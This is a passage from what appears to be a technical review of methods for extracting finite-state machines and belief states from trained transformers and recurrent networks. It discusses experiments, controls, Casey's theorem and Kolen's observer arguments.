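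Modern networks need the same control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders fitted to Pythia language models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, with ones fitted to versions of these models with randomized weights. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a small number of active features. Automated scores for how well these features could be explained were similar for the trained and randomized models. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a related result for a network that designs molecules. Linear decoders predicted a molecule's drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network's activations and 0.581 from an untrained network's. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but the decoder scores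 did not reflect the change.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In the preprint *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) combined most of these checks in a test on small transformers. The preprint first appeared in May 2026, and a later revision added the untrained network and the visible input history as controls for the transition table.

The data came from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The transition probabilities were the same throughout, but X varied how clearly the symbols reveal the states. In the easy case, three of the states each emit one particular symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard case, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time. For each of three levels, X trained five two-layer transformers with different random seeds. Training stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor's.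 (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

X then ran K-means with four cells on the activations from one layer, and used the true hidden states to match each cell to a state. Both steps used calibration sequences. He counted the moves between cells on separate sequences and compared the resulting table T̂ with the true transition matrix T. The error for each row is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

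Dᵢ = Σⱼ T(i, j) ln[T(i, j) / T̂(i, j)]

The transition error is the average over the four rows. It is zero only if the tables are identical. For example, if the true row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and the recovered row is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), that row's error is 0.17. A table with 0.25 in every entry would have an error of 0.37 on this process, so an error near that value means the recovered transitions are no better than equal odds.

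| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one, and the difference of about 0.006 is well within the variation between seeds. With only the shuffled and random controls, this case would have looked like the best evidence for learned states. Training clearly helped only in the medium case, where the trained network had the lower error for all five seeds, by 0.049 on average. In the hard case, the trained network did no better than the controls.

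X repeated the experiment with a second transition matrix. The errors again rose as the symbols became less informative, from 0.158 to 0.324 to 0.466. With shuffled labels, the errors were 0.441, 0.465 and 0.486. The pattern therefore does not depend on one choice of transition probabilities, though this comparison does not include an untrained network.

#### How much the latest symbol explains

The control based on the last four symbols is too easy to beat, since it does worse than random labels. X turned the last four symbols into a list of zeros and ones and ran K-means on it, which evidently gives a poor division. A simpler control would use only the latest symbol, with the six symbols sorted into four cells. In the easy case, the natural groups are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. In the medium case, a reasonable choice is {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 6} and {5}.

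The preprint gives the probabilities of the process, so the error for these cells can be calculated without running a network. It is about 0.10 in the easy case and 0.17 in the medium case, lower than for the trained networks. These cells would match the true hidden state about 51% of the time in the easy case and 45% in the medium case, compared with 49% and 43% for the cells from the trained networks. Both the grouping and X's naming of the cells use knowledge of the process.

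The K-means cells may therefore record little more than the latest symbol. Training could still have improved the medium case by teaching the network which symbols have similar implications, but the transition errors are not evidence that the cells also keep information about earlier symbols. Comparing each vector's cell with the latest symbol would test this directly.

The visible input also explains why belief states can be decoded from the activations. X trained linear decoders to predict the exact belief states from the activations, and in the easy case they accounted for 92.5% of the variance. Decoders for the untrained networks were about as accurate at all three levels. Decoders that used only the last four symbols did slightly better in the easy case and much better in the other two. The results show that the activations contain information about the belief states, but not that it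 got there through training.

X also tested whether the current cell is enough to predict the next. In the easy case, knowing the current cell lowered the average prediction loss by 0.104 nats, and knowing the previous one as well lowered it by another 0.011. In the medium case, the reductions were 0.032 and 0.005. A table that uses only the current cell is therefore a fair approximation in both cases. In the hard case, knowing the current cell barely lowered the loss.

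#### Why the hard case may have failed

X suggests that networks in the hard case may use a smoother representation without four distinct regions. The stopping rule may explain the result more simply. According to the published probabilities, knowing the hidden state improves prediction by only about 0.019 nats per symbol over always predicting the overall symbol frequencies. A network that had learned only those frequencies would therefore be within 0.02 nats of the best predictor, close enough for training to stop. The networks in the hard case were on average 0.0190 nats from the best predictor, so they may not have learned to track the states. If so, the result is not evidence about how a transformer would represent them.

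#### Activation swaps and state forcing

The remaining checks change the network's activations. In an activation swap, X replaced the activation at one position with a donor activation from another sequence and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. If the cells are useful states, a donor from the same cell should change the prediction less than one from a different cell. The gap is the difference between these two effects.

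State forcing replaces an activation with the centre of a cell, rather than with a donor activation. X replaced the activation at position 12 with the centre of the cell for a chosen hidden state, then measured how far the prediction was from that state's true symbol probabilities. As controls, he made the same measurement with the centre of a wrong cell and with the network unchanged.

| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
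|---|---|---|---|
| swap: donor from the same cell | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| swap: donor from a different cell | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| swap: gap | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| forcing: unchanged network | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| forcing: right centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| forcing: wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium cases, the right centre moved the predictions much closer to the target, while the wrong centre moved them slightly further away. Zero error is not realistic, because the target assumes certainty about the hidden state, which the visible symbols never give. In the hard case, the right and wrong centres helped equally, probably because both just moved the predictions towards the overall average.

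The results show that the cells separate activations with different predictions. How much more they show depends on the layer. X calls it "resid_post_1", which in the usual zero-based numbering is the output of the second and last layer. If so, only the step that converts an activation into a prediction would remain, and a swap would replace the recipient's prediction with the donor's. Comparing the predictions of unchanged sequences would give the same information.

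Neither intervention tests the transition table, because both measure the prediction at the position where X changed the activation. A test of the transitions would change the activation at an earlier layer, so that attention could carry the effect to later positions, and compare the predictions there with those of the extracted machine. It would also repeat the interventions on an untrained network, because even without training, a donor from the same cell will usually be closer to the original activation and so change the output less.

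The experiment is also very different from an ordinary extraction. The networks were tiny, and X gave K-means the correct number of states and used the true hidden states to name the cells. An analyst studying a language model would have neither the number nor the names, so X makes no claim about state machines in large language models.

### Testing equivalent histories

The strictest behavioural check is based on the definition of a state as a class of histories with the same future. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this definition into a test that needs only the model's predictions.

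They developed it because a common test can be misleading. That test counts how often the model's top prediction for the next symbol is legal. Under the no-000 rule, a model that always predicts 1 scores 100% without keeping track of anything, because a 1 is legal after every legal prefix.

Checking all possible next symbols is better, but it still can't distinguish some states. Both 0 and 1 are legal after the prefixes 1 and 10, so a model that confuses the states these prefixes lead to can still predict the legal next symbols correctly. Only the two-symbol continuation 00 exposes the mistake, since 100 is legal and 1000 is not.

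Vafa and colleagues give a larger example based on Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns. In their version, play continues until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column equal odds has predictions that don't depend on the board, yet every move it might make is legal in more than 99% of the possible states.

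The test has two parts. One, the compression test, takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts any continuation after only one of them. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. A pair of prefixes scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.

For each pair of prefixes that lead to different states, the distinction test compares the shortest continuations that should be legal after the first prefix but not the second with those that the model accepts after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true. The compression and distinction tests are both necessary. The model that always predicts 1 treats all prefixes alike, so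 it passes the compression test perfectly but has zero recall.

#### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as north or east. The correct state consists of the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks. The probe in the table is a linear decoder for the current intersection.

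| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes almost always chooses a legal turn, and a decoder can recover the current location from its activations. Yet when two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, the model accepts different continuations for them in nine out of ten cases. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but treats equivalent histories differently half the time. A state machine that faithfully reproduced this model would need far more states than the map, and minimization could not merge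 the extra states because the model responds differently in them.

The threshold makes the compression test severe, because a pair of prefixes fails if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried other thresholds and other definitions of acceptance. The failures also had practical consequences. For the model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns.

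The test gave similar results in other settings. Two transformers trained on the board game Othello did about equally well on the older tests. The one trained on artificial games also did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Eight large language models were generally good at solving seating puzzles for three people but poor at compression. GPT-4, for example, solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. According to the paper's text, all eight models scored 0.40 or lower on compression, but its table lists one at 0.53.

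Vafa and colleagues compare a model with a known automaton. When no automaton is known, the analyst can compare the network with the extracted machine instead. When the machine puts two prefixes in the same state, the analyst runs the same continuations after both. If the network responds differently, the machine has merged prefixes that the network distinguishes. In a minimized machine, at least one continuation produces different outputs from any two distinct states. The analyst can run that continuation through the network after a prefix that leads to each state. If the network gives the same response both times, at least one of the machine's two outputs doesn't match the network's.

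## When a network's states do not form a finite grammar

Every check so far tests whether a particular machine describes the network. A machine can fail these checks because the analyst built it badly or because no finite machine would pass. The second can happen when the network's future output depends on distinctions between infinitely many latent states, so that finer divisions keep producing new states.

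### Nearby states that diverge

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that some systems defeat any division into cells. One of his examples has a single number between 0 and 1 as its state and reads no input. At each step, the number doubles and loses its whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

Suppose the analyst divides the range into three equal cells, A, B and C. The table follows two starting points that are 0.001 apart.

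| Step | From 0.100 | Cell | From 0.101 | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | A | 0.101 | A |
| 3 | 0.800 | C | 0.808 | C |
| 6 | 0.400 | B | 0.464 | B |
| 7 | 0.800 | C | 0.928 | C |
| 8 | 0.600 | B | 0.856 | C |
| 9 | 0.200 | A | 0.712 | C |

A gap of 0.001 between two states doubles at every step and reaches 0.512 after nine. Smaller cells only delay the separation. Halving the width of every cell keeps the two states in the same cell for one more step, so going from a thousand cells to a million adds only about ten steps.

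In the transition table, states in A move to A or B, those in B move to C or A, and those in C move to B or C. With any number of equal cells, doubling stretches each one over exactly two cells, so an analyst who splits cells until no conflict remains will never finish. No finite machine can reproduce this system exactly from every starting point. A deterministic machine with n states and no input must start repeating within n steps, but from an irrational starting point the sequence of cells never settles into a repeating pattern.

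Kolen showed the same effect, called sensitivity to initial conditions, in a recurrent network with three tanh units and no input. The output is A or B, depending on the sign of the first unit. He started the network from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some of the states produced A and others B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region where the network's states stay.

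Divergence matters for extraction only if it affects the output. Suppose some units behave chaotically, but the output never depends on them. A grid would divide their range into many cells with random-looking transitions, but all those cells would lead to the same outputs for any later input. They would therefore count as one state under Myhill and Nerode's definition, which Kolen also uses.

### How the observer's cells can change the language

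Kolen also argued, with Jordan Pollack, that the way an observer divides a system's states can determine how complex its language appears. This is called the observers' paradox. The argument uses the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machine needed to recognize them. Regular languages need only a DFA. Context-free languages may also need a stack, an unlimited memory in which the machine can reach only the top item. Context-sensitive languages may need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere, but whose length is limited in proportion to the input's.

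Imagine a white dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is to the right of a vertical line and l if it is to the left. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, and Kolen calls each such pair of runs a sentence. A wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, such as rrrrllll, rrrrlllll and rrrrrllll. Collecting the sentences from wheels at many speeds gives a language of the form

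rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ, for every n above 0

This language is context-free but not regular, because a machine has to count the r's to know how many l's may follow. If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the sentences have three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. That language is context-sensitive and not context-free, although the wheels are the same. Kolen concludes that a system's complexity class depends on how the researcher observes it.

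The example depends on pooling wheels of every speed. A single wheel produces at most three sentences with two regions and seven with three, and any finite set of strings is a regular language. An analyst normally studies one trained network with fixed weights. If that network accepts or rejects strings, its output determines which strings belong to the language before the analyst draws any cells. The paradox is a greater problem for graphs of reasoning steps, where the cell labels are the only symbols and there is no accept-or-reject output to check them against.

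Kolen accepts that an extracted machine can be useful even if the network is not a finite-state machine. An engineer who wants a grammar can discard the network after the extraction. He compares training to the interior methods of linear programming, which move through the inside of a solution space to reach a solution on its edge.

### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organize its latent space into cells that mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. The theorem applies to networks that have a fixed, finite number of units and give the same answers as the automaton despite small amounts of noise in their latent states, such as rounding errors.

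*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (the abbreviation stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) describes the result as a set of separate regions, one for each state of the automaton. Each region has a nonempty interior, meaning that it contains at least a small ball rather than just scattered points. It then uses such regions to define when a network behaves as a finite-state machine. If Xᵢ is the region for state i, and the automaton moves from state i to state j on symbol σ, then

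f(Xᵢ, σ) ⊆ Xⱼ

where f is the network's update. Every vector in one region must therefore move into the same next region. The regions do not have to fill the latent space.

The theorem also constrains how the network handles loops. In the no-000 automaton, state A returns to itself on a 1. A network that follows this rule robustly must have an attractive set for the symbol 1, which draws in nearby latent states as the network reads repeated 1s. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues explain in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that Casey's result also supports grid extraction, because a finite number of equal cells is always enough to cover the regions without ambiguity. Blair and Pollack (1995) state in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that the grid method will therefore recover the automaton if the resolution is fine enough. But finding a sufficient resolution may still be impractical.

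Casey also concluded that noisy networks of finite size can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof was technically incorrect, and Casey corrected it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen similarly found that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces the computational power of a broader class of systems to that of finite automata.

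The theorem assumes that a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, so it can't show that a particular trained network does. Many networks in the extraction literature may not meet this condition, because they classify short strings correctly but make more mistakes on long ones. Tiňo, Horne and their co-workers drew diagrams of this failure, in which regions that first act as states of the automaton gradually break down as the network repeatedly reads the same symbol. They note that analysts can still extract the correct automaton from such networks, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

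The theorem also doesn't cover networks that count without limit or networks whose relevant output is a continuously varying probability. Transformers don't meet its conditions either, because their latent state grows with the length of the text.

### Counting without a stack

The simplest language that requires unlimited counting is aⁿbⁿ, which contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A DFA would need a different state for every number of a's. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes how recurrent networks with only two hidden units learn to predict such strings. The network reads one string after another. It cannot predict when the first b of a string will come, but from then on it should predict the remaining b's and then the a that begins the next string.

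The trained network counts by changing its distance from a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. As the network reads a's, its latent state moves closer and closer to one fixed point. The first b moves the state near a second fixed point, which repels it. Each further b pushes the state further away, until the last one takes it across the boundary beyond which the output layer predicts an a. In an idealized version with a starting distance d and a rate λ between 0 and 1,

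distance after n a's = dλⁿ

distance after n a's and m b's = dλⁿ⁻ᵐ

The distance returns to d exactly when m = n. If λ is one-half and the string is aaabbb, the distance shrinks to d/2, d/4 and d/8, then grows to d/4, d/2 and d.

In one trained network, the rates were −0.775 for a and −1.36 for b. These are eigenvalues, the factors by which the update stretches or shrinks distances in a particular direction near a fixed point. Their product is close to 1, as the idealized version requires. Because both are negative, the state jumps to the other side of the fixed point at each step.

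No finite division of the state space can keep all these counts apart, because the strings a, aa, aaa and so on lead to infinitely many states, and some cell must contain infinitely many of them. Those states are not equivalent, since each requires a different number of b's. Processing the b's drives nearby states apart, much as doubling does in Kolen's example, but here the network uses the divergence to recover the count.

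Wiles and colleagues report that many networks trained on strings with n from 1 to 11 also predicted n = 12 and 13 correctly, and one predicted n = 18. Even the small step from 11 to 13 rules out a network that had only built a separate state for each length in the training data, because it would have had no states for longer strings. In another experiment, the researchers kept a change to the weights only if it improved the predictions. A network trained this way reached n = 49, at one point jumping there from n = 42.

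Counting is difficult to learn by ordinary gradient training. The best weights are close to values where a fixed point switches from attracting to repelling, so a small change to them can completely alter the network's behaviour. During training, networks repeatedly reached the solution and then lost it.

The same mechanism extends to aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive and so in a higher class of the Chomsky hierarchy than aⁿbⁿ. The network only needs a second counter of the same kind. While reading the b's, it counts down in one direction and up in another to prepare for the c's. In one network, the matched rates were 0.725 with 1.42 and 0.762 with 1.34, ignoring the signs. A language's place in the hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a continuous system.

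Counting this way depends on precision. At a rate of 0.775, twenty a's shrink the distance to 0.6% of its original value, and noise of that size would make the count unreliable. Casey's corollary means that no finite, noisy network can count without limit. Wiles and colleagues accept this, but argue that a finite automaton can still be the wrong description. They point out that a four-gigabyte computer is strictly a finite-state machine with 2 to the power 2³⁵ states, but it is more useful to think of it as a general computer with limited memory.

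An automaton for aⁿbⁿ up to n = 49 needs 100 states, while the dynamical description needs only two fixed points and the rates around them. The shorter description also explains why the network can handle strings longer than those in its training data, and why it errs more often as strings get longer. The 100-state automaton has a fixed limit that it does not explain. The nested-bracket machines that Weiss and colleagues extracted with L* grew by one level with every counterexample, as one would expect if their networks were counting.

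### Belief states that never repeat

Networks that predict random sequences can have infinitely many relevant states for a different reason. An ideal predictor has to distinguish all the belief states of the process, and even the two-coin example has infinitely many.

A process's belief-state geometry is the set of all belief states it can produce. If the process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. Each new symbol moves the point by a fixed rule, and the reachable points can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. If a network represents these beliefs accurately, its states would have no natural gaps where an analyst could draw cell boundaries.

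Merging nearby beliefs causes smaller prediction errors than merging counts. In the coin example, starting from even odds, the chance of another head is 80.8% after four heads in a row and approaches 82.2% as the run continues. Putting all longer runs in the same cell as the four-head run therefore changes the prediction by less than 1.5 percentage points. The resulting machine is inexact but can be small and useful, and its extra prediction loss measures what the division leaves out. Merging different counts in aⁿbⁿ, by contrast, makes the network's prediction completely wrong when the string should end.

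#### From small transformers to language models

Shai and colleagues (2024) started this line of work by showing that small transformers trained on data from an HMM encode its belief states linearly, so a linear decoder can recover their geometry from the activations. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether the same is true of ordinary language models never trained on data from the HMM. They gave six open models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 symbols written as letters such as F, Q and V. The sequences came from 40 HMMs in four families, three of which they designed for the study.

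The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. Linear decoders trained on later positions recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 means the decoders accounted for all the variance. Randomly reassigning the beliefs to activations reduced R² to almost zero.

Shuffling is a weak control here, since the decoders in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* did about as well on untrained transformers. Balcells and colleagues also tested other explanations. In one family of HMMs, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief state exactly, so decoding can't show which of the two the model represents. In two other families, decoders recovered the beliefs better from activations than from the true next-symbol probabilities. But when sequences contained only short-range patterns, the decoders still scored surprisingly well in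 three of the four representative cases.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief encoded at the last ten positions with a different one and measured the model's next prediction. In roughly the last third of the layers, the prediction moved close to what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The experiment shows that these directions in the activations affect the output. But a belief state contains the next-symbol probabilities, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment does not show whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead.

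#### Predicting from a finite window

A network can predict an HMM well without carrying a belief from step to step. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on an HMM with three hidden states and three symbols. Its attention concentrated on a few recent symbols, and its learned output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight symbols, which they calculated from the theory.

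A rule that uses only the last eight symbols has a finite machine, with one state for each possible window. With three symbols, the machine has up to 3⁸ = 6,561 states before minimization. But the linear predictor needs only 72 weights, one for each combination of window position, symbol in that position and possible next symbol.

Dai and colleagues then studied pretrained language models. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, they could decode the correct belief state almost perfectly and recover a noisy version of its fractal pattern. Changing the activations in the first few layers had little effect on predictions of a slowly changing process, even though the belief was already decodable there. In a small OLMo model, interventions failed at every layer despite accurate decoding. Of the representations they tested in the Qwen model, the predictions of a finite-window method affected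 the output most across both kinds of process. They conclude that language models use finite-window approximations rather than optimal step-by-step inference.

This finding is compatible with the claim by Balcells and colleagues that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction. When old symbols have little influence on the current belief, a short window is enough to calculate it approximately, and a decoder will then find the belief in the activations. In their study, the 9-billion-parameter model was typically as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. A direct test would use a slowly changing process and pairs of histories that end in the same eight symbols but imply different beliefs. A network with an eight-symbol window would make the same prediction for both histories in a pair.

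### Discrete behaviour from continuous movement

Recurrent networks can imitate a hidden Markov model (HMM) without giving each hidden state its own region. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to generate sequences with the same statistics as sequences from various HMMs. A recurrent network's update is deterministic, so they fed in random numbers at each step.

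Without this noise, each network settled into a single fixed point rather than a separate one for each hidden state. With noise, its latent state moved around closed loops. It spent most of its time in slow regions, each favouring a different output, and crossed quickly between them. A small group of units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, started the crossings when enough noise had built up.

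Clustering these latent states would probably find the slow regions, and counting the moves between them would give a reasonable table of transition probabilities. The table would not explain the transitions, because the time of the next one depends on where the state is within its region and on the incoming noise.

The number of slow regions did not indicate the number of hidden states either. In one family, the hidden states form a chain, and each state's output probabilities lie between those of its neighbours. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of states from two to five, the networks developed no additional slow regions. This is partly due to the design of the chains. In the five-state chain, a process in any of the three middle states has about a 95% chance of leaving it at each step, so there is almost no lingering for the network to reproduce. More complex HMMs, in which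 any state could follow any other or the states formed a ring, did produce several loops that connected different slow regions.

### Refining the division until the machine stops growing

To check whether a finite machine exists, an analyst can divide the network's latent states more and more finely and see whether the minimized machine stops growing. Blair and Pollack developed this test for small recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s.

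1. Divide the reachable latent states into two cells, those the network accepts and those it rejects.
2. Split each cell according to which cell its states move to on a 0 and on a 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until every cell has only one successor for each symbol.

This is the procedure for minimizing an automaton, applied directly to the latent space. It never stops if the network's language is not regular, but when it does stop, the resulting machine matches the network exactly on strings of any length.

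A computer can't handle every point in a continuous space, so Blair and Pollack used a lattice of points and moved each latent state to the nearest one. The procedure must stop on a finite lattice, so they ran it at two resolutions and compared the sizes of the resulting machines. The networks had two hidden units and had learned Tomita's original small training sets, one for each grammar. The table shows the networks for grammars 4 and 6 at two stages of training.

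| Tomita grammar | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | States in the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 passes | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 passes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 passes | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

The networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 passes through the training data, although a small automaton fits all the strings they had learned. These networks had learned a continuous rule that fits the same strings. Such a small training set does not favour the regular rule over the continuous one, so this result may not carry over to networks trained on thousands of strings.

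The change from one kind of rule to the other can be sudden. After 371 passes, the network for grammar 4 classified its training strings correctly, but the test at the finer resolution produced machines with up to 2,564 states. After one more pass, which moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, the test stopped at the correct four states, a change that accuracy on the training strings would not have revealed.

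Blair and Pollack describe comparing two resolutions as strong empirical evidence rather than a formal proof, and the result for grammar 5 shows why. The machine shrank from 21 states to 7 on the finer lattice, which suggests that the coarser one had created false distinctions. The network's latent states also formed no obvious clusters, so an analyst looking at a plot might have wrongly concluded that it had no finite machine.

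Even when a network has no finite grammar and the process never stops, the intermediate machines can reveal some exact finite rules that the network obeys. These machines are non-deterministic, but if every path for a string ends in a rejecting state, the network must reject that string. From the first few machines for grammar 2, Blair and Pollack could infer that the network rejects every string ending in 1 and accepts every nonempty repetition of 10.

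The lattice method does not scale, since 50 units with 200 values each would need 200⁵⁰ points. For larger networks, the analyst can either use more K-means cells or give L* more time, with longer strings and a minimized machine at each stage. If the machine keeps growing, the network's states may not form a finite grammar, or errors in the transition table may be preventing states from merging. The pattern of growth can help narrow down the cause. A machine for aⁿbⁿ gains two states each time the largest n it can handle increases by one. For x → 2x mod 1, the number of cells must double for each further step the analyst wants to predict. For belief states, the machine may keep growing while its predictions barely improve, and the analyst can stop when the remaining loss is small enough for the purpose.
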